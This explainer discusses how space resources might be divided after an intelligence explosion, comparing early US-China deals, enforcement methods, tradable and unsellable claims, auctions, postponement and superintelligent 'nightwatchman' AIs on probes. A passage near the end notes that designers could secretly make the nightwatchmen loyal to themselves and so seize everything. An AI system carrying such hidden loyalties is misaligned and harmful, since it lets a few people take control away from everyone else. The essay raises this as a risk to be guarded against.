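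The strongest party has the most to give up, so its rivals might offer it a larger share in return for its cooperation. The contest model supports this idea. Suppose one of two parties gains four times as much bargaining power from each unit of effort. The risk is still 50%, and the stronger party gets two-thirds of whatever survives. Allowing for the risk, the stronger party can expect 33 units out of 100 and the weaker party 17. A binding split of 80:20 would leave both better off and make the resources much more likely to survive, though the weaker party might resent it.

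The leader may also need to give up less than it thinks. Kokotajlo says Chinese AI progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. If he is right, the United States would lose less of its lead through restraint than people who argue for racing usually assume. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

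Giving the stronger country a larger share wouldn't remove the commitment problem. A country that accepted 80% while it was ahead might demand 95% once it was further ahead, and the weaker country would expect this. The deal works only if something holds the stronger country to it, such as early arrangements that it would lose a lot by undoing.

If governments expect to sign an agreement in 2035 that gives each a share in proportion to its power that year, each has reason to gain as much power as it can beforehand. They might also prepare threats of sabotage just to win concessions for dropping them. To avoid this, the agreement could base shares on something that can no longer change, such as each country's population or economic output in 2025.

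## Early agreements and other ways to divide space resources

Rivals can agree on shares most easily while each still thinks it might lose. The United States and China may be in this position before an intelligence explosion, like people who have to buy fire insurance before a fire because nobody will sell it afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for dividing at least some future resources while neither country knows which will lead, even though both would understand the stakes better if they waited.

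### What two uncertain rivals could gain

Suppose two states compete for 100 units of space resources, and the winner takes everything. Each values a share at the square root of its size, so 100 units are worth 10 to it and 25 units are worth 5. If each has an even chance of winning, the contest is worth half of 10, or 5, to each state, the same as a guaranteed 25 units. Both could therefore receive 25 units, with 50 left to divide. If they split everything evenly, each gets 50 units, twice the amount it would have accepted instead of competing.

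If one state is 90% likely to win, the contest is worth 9 to it, so it would accept no less than 81 units. Its rival's chance is worth 1, so the rival would accept as little as 1 unit. That leaves only 18 units to gain from a deal. If one side's chance of winning is *p*, the gain is 200*p*(1 − *p*) units, which is largest at even odds and falls to about 2 when one side is 99% likely to win.

Waiting is a worse prospect for both states even if neither knows whom the delay will favour. Suppose both expect one of them to pull ahead to 90:10 within a year, and each is equally likely to be the leader. If they wait and then split the 18 units evenly, the leader gets 90 and the other gets 10. Today, each state values an even chance of 90 or 10 the same as a certain 40, which is 10 less than it would get from an even split now.

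The gain from an early agreement depends on how quickly extra units lose their value. In Forethought's example, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, and each side values every tenfold increase equally. With even odds of winning, each side would settle for a certain 100 units, or 1% of the total. A state would accept an even split until it was about 92% sure of winning. If value instead grew with the square root of the units, it would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed 71%.

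If a state values every unit equally, an even chance of 100 units is worth 50 to it. Two such states would together demand everything there was to divide, so a deal would benefit them only by avoiding the damage of a contest. If fighting and sabotage would waste 20 units, a deal would save 20, whether the odds were 50:50 or 90:10. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and comfortable is closer to the square-root case. A leader who wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible would have much less reason to sign early.

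Forethought also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand 64 units and no deal would be possible. This kind of mistake is more likely when companies and governments hide their progress. The odds may already be changing, if the United States is about to dominate space launches or China is about to outbuild it on Earth.

Individuals could make early deals too. In one of Forethought's examples, Beth pays Bill if space resources become available for private ownership by 2060, and Bill pays Beth if they don't. Bill wants as many stars as he can get, while Beth wants to be sure of a comfortable life, so the deal makes both better off. But courts in common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Beth and Bill could deposit money with a third party now, but that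 might be tiny compared with the wealth they were betting on. Such deals would also tend to move galaxies from people who are easily satisfied to people who aren't.

### How rivals might enforce an early deal

Deals made in ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power, according to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a newsletter summary of the argument. But a deal signed at even odds must still hold later, when one side could easily win without it, and a reader replied that history is full of powerful parties that broke their earlier deals. In 1994, for example, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

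Both countries could try to grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to be tempted to cheat. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to each country. A country that cheats gets 20 for one year, but then the deal collapses and each country gets 6 a year. Cheating gains 10 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year, so it doesn't pay for a government that cares about at least the three years after that. But if cheating brings a decisive strategic advantage, the other country can't punish it. The arrangement therefore works only if each side can see what the other is building and no single violation can be decisive.

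The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences. Each stayed vulnerable to the other, which made a first strike less attractive. Forethought worries that a country could build the decisive technologies of an intelligence explosion in secret, whereas a national missile shield would be much harder to hide.

A shorter deal would require less trust. It might cover only the resources that people could use within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible, since governments didn't know what the continent would be worth. When the 30 years were up, they agreed to ban mining, but mining there was still unprofitable. If factories on the Moon were already very profitable, both countries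 might spend the last years of a deal competing for a better position in the next one.

AI could make promises harder to break. A government could give an AI system the power to retaliate against any violation in proportion to how serious it was. The Soviet Union built a much cruder system, called Dead Hand, to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. A country could also install a system that would damage its own factories if it broke the deal. Its rival would want to inspect that system, and would still have to worry that the builders could switch it off.

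The two countries might instead jointly build an AI-run military to enforce their agreement, strong enough to stop either of them. If people commanded it, each country would try to win over the generals. Forethought suggests that jointly designed AI systems could be almost impossible to corrupt, because both countries could check the systems' motives. Nobody can yet check an AI system's motives that reliably.

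Or the countries could merge some of their activities. Members of the European Union merged their trade policies, and most also merged their currencies, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Goldstein and Salib have proposed that rival powers develop the most advanced AI jointly. Of all these ideas, a merger requires the most trust at the start, but it also looks the most credible, because a country that depends on its partner's chips and engineers has a much weaker fallback if it leaves.

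In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, ending in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A division of galaxies would have to last much longer than either. Forethought is fairly unsure that any mixture of these methods would work, but is more hopeful than not.

### Mistakes and autocracies

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council got their vetoes in 1945, when they had just won a war and India was still a British colony. India now has more people than any of the five but no veto, and any of them can block a change to the rules. An agreement signed in 2030 to divide space might look just as dated by 2100 and be even harder to revise.

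Individuals could also sign away things they don't yet understand. Forethought compares them to children, who aren't allowed to take on debts or sign long contracts because they can't appreciate what they would be giving up. It suggests guardrails such as requiring people to pass a test before making such a deal, or letting a later AI system cancel deals that were foolish given what people knew at the time. The simplest guardrail is to cap how much people can stake. If the cap were 10% of their eventual claim, even the worst decision would leave them with the other 90%. A cap would also suit governments, which are unlikely to let the other side cancel a deal because it regrets it.

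A deal with China might give an autocracy a share of the universe forever. If every other country kept to the agreement, nobody outside could help the people living there, and a dictator whose AI guards always stayed loyal might never lose power.

How much a deal would add to that danger depends on what would happen without one. If both governments are equally likely to win, the Chinese government already has a 50% chance of getting everything, so an even split keeps its expected share at 50% and prevents either government from ruling everywhere. If the United States were 90% likely to win, an even split would raise the Chinese government's expected share from 10% to 50%. A 90:10 split would keep it at 10%, and in the square-root example China would gladly accept that. The objection is therefore strong against a deal that gives China much more than its odds of winning, and much weaker against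 one that follows those odds. Unfortunately, a deal that follows the odds also most resembles a division by power.

People may still disagree about whether guaranteeing a dictator a tenth of space is better than a 10% chance that the dictator gets all of it. The split may appeal to people who think a universe that is nine-tenths free is nearly as good as a wholly free one, since people could compare the two systems, trade and perhaps move. Others may prefer the gamble because they can't accept agreeing to any tyranny. But even if the dictator lost, freedom wouldn't be guaranteed, because a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens' labour.

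An agreement could limit what each government does with its share. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* suggests adding a right to emigrate alongside the epilogue's bans on slavery and torture. Leaving another galaxy would be impractical for a human body, but a digital person could leave as a signal if the government let them use the transmitter.

Even a good agreement between countries wouldn't decide which people got the resources. Most of the other proposals address that. They differ in whether the powerful would accept them, whether they would be fairer than a division by power, and whether they would give people less reason to compete for power now.

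### Equal claims that people can sell

Forethought describes a "star credit", a certificate that would give each American citizen an equal claim on certain stars. Citizens could keep their claims or sell them. People in the epilogue to *AI 2040* also hold claims that they may sell. Equal claims are easy to explain and give everyone the same start.

Russia tried something similar with its state companies. From October 1992, every citizen could get a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares. Prices rose about 25-fold that year, and few Russians had ever owned a share. Many sold their vouchers almost immediately, usually for less than $20. At those prices, all of Russian industry was worth about $12 billion. By 2008, the gas company Gazprom alone was worth more than $300 billion.

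The vouchers were only part of the reason a few people ended up with so much. Managers and workers could buy large stakes in their own companies on special terms. In 1995 the government also let several bankers acquire some of the most valuable companies cheaply, in auctions that the bankers' own banks ran. Even if a government avoided both mistakes, people could still sell their claims for too little.

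Plan A's dividend reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, according to *Introducing Plan A*, so hardly anyone would have to sell a galaxy to buy food. Sellers' ignorance of what their claims are worth might be a greater problem than it was in Russia, because a gas company had customers and pipelines, while nobody has ever used a galaxy. If most people come to believe, as *On Owning Galaxies* argues, that property won't survive superintelligence, they might sell their claims for almost nothing to the few who think it will. AI advisers could warn them against selling, but the buyers would have AI advisers too.

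The powerful would probably accept this rule more readily than any other equal division, since they could buy back much of what they gave up. For the same reason, it would do little to reduce jockeying. People would have reason to save money to buy galaxies, and a founder who hoped to buy a million claims would still have reason to get rich before others did.

### Waiting periods and claims that nobody can sell

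A critic of the epilogue notes that the Space Governance Plan considers making people wait before they can sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic. A five-year wait would have let Russians get past the worst of their inflation and learn what a share was, but it would not have made them as rich as the buyers.

The loss of Native American land shows what can happen when a waiting period ends. In 1887, Congress began dividing tribal land into plots for individual Native Americans, who normally couldn't sell them for 25 years. Many plots later passed to white buyers, sometimes after officials had lifted the restriction early. By 1934, Native Americans had lost about two-thirds of the land they had held in 1887, although the government had sold a large part of the lost land as "surplus".

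In Alaska, Congress instead gave land and money to corporations whose shareholders were Alaska Natives. The 1971 law granted them some 44 million acres and almost a billion dollars, and barred the shareholders from selling their shares for twenty years. As the ban neared its end, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and, with them, the land. Congress then extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The original law gave no shares to children born after 1971, so some corporations have since issued shares to them.

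The critic of the epilogue would permanently ban selling space claims, borrowing against them, or leasing them for a thousand years. Similar limits already exist. American law stops workers from signing away most of their pension rights, and no country lets people sell themselves into slavery. The ban would keep holdings equal for as long as someone enforced it, and it would make money much less useful in competing for galaxies.

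But someone without a rocket would need to pay a company to reach their galaxy, and might have nothing to offer except part of what the company's probe built there. If the company could demand 99%, the owner would effectively have sold the galaxy. Capping the company's share at, say, half would prevent this, though companies might then ignore the least attractive galaxies. The ban on sales would also stop harmless exchanges, such as one distant galaxy for a few nearby stars, unless the rules allowed people to swap claims. Powerful people would like the ban less than tradable claims because they could never buy back what they had conceded.

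### Releasing space in stages

The planners also consider releasing 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. People who weren't alive for the first stage could share in a later one, and each generation could correct the mistakes of the one before. If one stage went badly, about 90% might still be left.

The physical loss from waiting is small. Light that leaves today can reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light-years away, and each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year. Waiting a year therefore loses roughly two of the 10 billion reachable galaxies, and waiting a century loses about 200.

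A greater danger is that the first owners would use their tenth to take the rest. If that tenth included the solar system, they would own the factories that made everyone else's probes. The solar system is a negligible part of the total, so a rule that counted only galaxies could give away most of the power in the first stage without anyone noticing. Staging would reduce jockeying only if people believed that the winners of the first stage wouldn't control the later ones.

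The critic of the epilogue proposes releasing space by distance, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years. A later competition or public vote would assign each further shell, also 1,000 light-years thick. Reaching the farthest galaxies would take about 16 million rounds, so the shells would have to become much thicker at some point. People might also have huge numbers of children, or copy themselves, to win more space in a later round.

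### A share for people who acted altruistically

The epilogue's reserve of 10% for altruists would give people a strong incentive to appear altruistic. If 10 million people qualified, they would share a billion galaxies, or 100 each. If everyone now alive shared the other nine billion equally, each person would get about 1.1. Someone could therefore multiply their holdings about ninetyfold by appearing altruistic, and a rich person who gave away a fortune in 2035 might be doing it as an investment.

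A superintelligent judge might detect this by reading years of messages and accounts, though people would have to trust whoever had trained it. A narrower prize would be easier to award. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information brings in. A space agreement could reward an engineer who reported hidden chips, or a company that gave up a lead to fix a safety problem. The powerful might accept giving up a tenth for this, especially if they expected to win some of it themselves. The prize would reduce jockeying most if governments announced the rules before the intelligence explosion, while people could still change their behavior.

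### Auctions

According to Forethought, people treated the idea of selling radio frequencies as a joke when economists first seriously proposed it. The first American auction raised more than $600 million, later ones raised tens of billions, and companies now routinely trade the licences. A government could sell stars in the same way, and they would tend to go to the buyers who valued them most and could pay.

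An auction divides stars in proportion to what bidders spend, so each person's share would depend on their wealth at the time of the sale. If the sale took place just after an intelligence explosion, owners of AI companies would have far more to spend than anyone else, so few other rules would give them a stronger reason to develop AI quickly.

Sharing the proceeds equally would make an auction much fairer. If there were one galaxy per person and each sold for $10,000, everyone would receive $10,000. This is like giving each person a galaxy that they could sell at the market price, except that people who did nothing would end up with cash instead of a galaxy, and anyone who wanted a galaxy would have to outbid investors for it.

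Auctions don't have to use money, however. Since 2005, food banks in the US network Feeding America have bid for donated food with an artificial currency, and those that serve more poor people receive more of this currency. In an auction for space, everyone could get the same number of points to spend only on space. Someone who wanted to visit relatives could bid for a nearby star, and someone who just wanted a lot of matter could bid for several remote galaxies. The rule would have to ban people from selling their points, or the rich would buy them. It would then reduce jockeying about as much as claims that nobody can sell, and the powerful would dislike it for the same reason.

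### Postponing the decision

People could also put off dividing space until they know more. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought suggests that countries restrict large-scale mining and settlement through a treaty, or that the United States set a precedent by restricting its own companies. The restrictions might take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. A government that thinks neither will happen would see no loss in signing the treaty.

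Small changes to laws might be enough for the farthest resources. A new space law could include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything there. Forethought expects little resistance to such a clause today. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill wants governments to read the Outer Space Treaty as clearly forbidding what he calls "seizers keepers".

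Postponement is urgent because it gets harder once settlement begins. According to 80,000 Hours, if several groups rush to settle independently, it may be much harder for people to agree on anything, including a pause to think about where they are going.

The new institutions could be temporary as well. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. If AI packed a century of progress into a decade, 19 years would bring nearly two centuries of progress, so Forethought suggests laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

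Intelsat shows how a temporary institution can win over reluctant members. The United States and its partners founded it under interim agreements in 1964 to build the first global network of communications satellites. The interim terms favoured the United States, which began with about 61% of the votes, but other countries joined partly because they knew those terms wouldn't last. Negotiations on definitive agreements began in 1969. Under these agreements, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes.

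This is unusually good evidence that a dominant country may give up some control when temporary rules end. But the United States needed other members, because a telephone network is of little use without people to call. A country with self-replicating factories on an asteroid could make full use of them even if nobody else took part.

The rules that apply after a temporary agreement expires matter as much as how long it lasts. If everyone may then take what they like, the strongest country only has to refuse every new proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. If the ban on taking resources continues until the members agree on a replacement, a weak country can refuse to agree until it gets a share. Powerful countries would probably accept a continuing ban for distant galaxies, but not for the solar system, where giving up off-world resources would limit their economies to roughly a billionth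 of the energy the Sun could supply.

Postponing the decision also leaves more time to compete for bargaining power, unless the agreement limits what people can gain by competing. A promise to decide fairly in 2060 would not reassure a government that expected its rival to be in charge by then.

*AI 2040 Plan A* describes particular rules for dividing space, but one of its authors explains in the comments that these were meant to make the future more concrete, and that by then people should mostly hand such questions to AI systems that are good at philosophy. The author concedes that making AI this good at philosophy may be very difficult. People who disagreed about how to divide space would also have reason to fight over how to train the AI.

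### A nightwatchman on every probe

Claims on other star systems would mean little if settlers could ignore them. In Forethought's version of the "nightwatchman" proposal, every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI with a narrow job. The name comes from Nozick, who used it for a similarly limited state that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts.

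After the probe landed, the nightwatchman would keep itself stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would watch the large factories and any new superintelligence, and stop the colonists from sending out probes without a copy of itself on board. It would also enforce a short universal code against taking other people's resources, racing wastefully, causing astronomical suffering or building anything that could destroy the universe. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

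The nightwatchman could also make long-distance deals possible. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to run simulations that Andy values, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so if Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for more than two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check Andy's computers and make him comply.

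A nightwatchman would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Ten billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each contain 10<sup>21</sup> stars. If a nightwatchman guarded every star and only one in a billion failed, a trillion would fail. That might be tolerable for most crimes, but some physicists think it may be possible to trigger a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If they are right, a single failure would be enough to allow that destruction.

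Using many different designs would protect against a common flaw but make it more likely that at least one design fails. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal bug. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony fails. With 100 independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, though probably only a few colonies would use that design. Variety is therefore safer unless one colony can destroy the rest, in which case a single, very carefully tested design is safer.

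The nightwatchmen would also lock in whatever code they carried. Forethought wants them to accept updates from legitimate authorities, such as a vote by everyone, but news of the vote would take billions of years to reach the farthest galaxies. If the code were easy to change, someone could seize control of it, but if it were too hard to change, an early mistake might last almost forever. Forethought therefore recommends careful reflection before the first probe leaves. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, although nobody could then stop a cruel government from torturing its own people.

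Colonists would live under close surveillance, and software that can detect a forbidden weapon could probably detect a dissident too. Forethought would not trust any current government with such a system. Long before any colony exists, whoever writes the nightwatchmen's instructions could also secretly make them loyal to themselves and end up owning everything. Rivals who expected nightwatchmen to be built would therefore have strong reason to compete over who designed them, unless they had already agreed to design them together.

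### How the rules compare

Countries could divide space resources among themselves by one rule and among their own citizens by another. Suppose the United States got 60% of the reachable galaxies, China 30% and the rest of the world 10%, and each group divided its share equally among its people. An American would get about 17 galaxies, a Chinese citizen about two, and anyone else about a sixth of one, so an American would have about a hundred times as much as a Nigerian. Equal division within countries is therefore a poor substitute for fair division between them, though it would still be much better than leaving everything to two governments.

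| Rule | Would the powerful accept it? | Is it fairer than a division by power? | Does it reduce jockeying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deal between leading powers | Perhaps, while the odds are close and both fear losing | Somewhat, but countries outside the deal may get nothing | Yes, if it is binding |
| Equal claims that people can sell | Probably, since they could buy many of them | Yes at first, but less as people sell | Little, because money would still buy galaxies |
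| Waiting period before sale | Probably | A little more than immediate sale | Little |
| Claims that nobody can sell | Reluctantly | Yes, for everyone who receives one | Yes, if someone protects the claims |
| Release in stages | Probably for distant galaxies | Yes, especially for later generations | Only if the first owners can't control later stages |
| A tenth for altruists | Probably | It depends on who judges | Somewhat, if it rewards acts that others can check |
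| Auction for money | Yes | Only if everyone shares the proceeds | No, and it may make it worse |
| Auction with equal points | Reluctantly | Yes | Yes, if nobody can sell points |
| Postponement under temporary institutions | For distant galaxies, but probably not for the solar system | It keeps a fair division possible | Only if nobody can gain a lasting lead in the meantime |
| Nightwatchmen | Yes, if they help to write the code | It depends on the division they protect | Only if rivals design them together |
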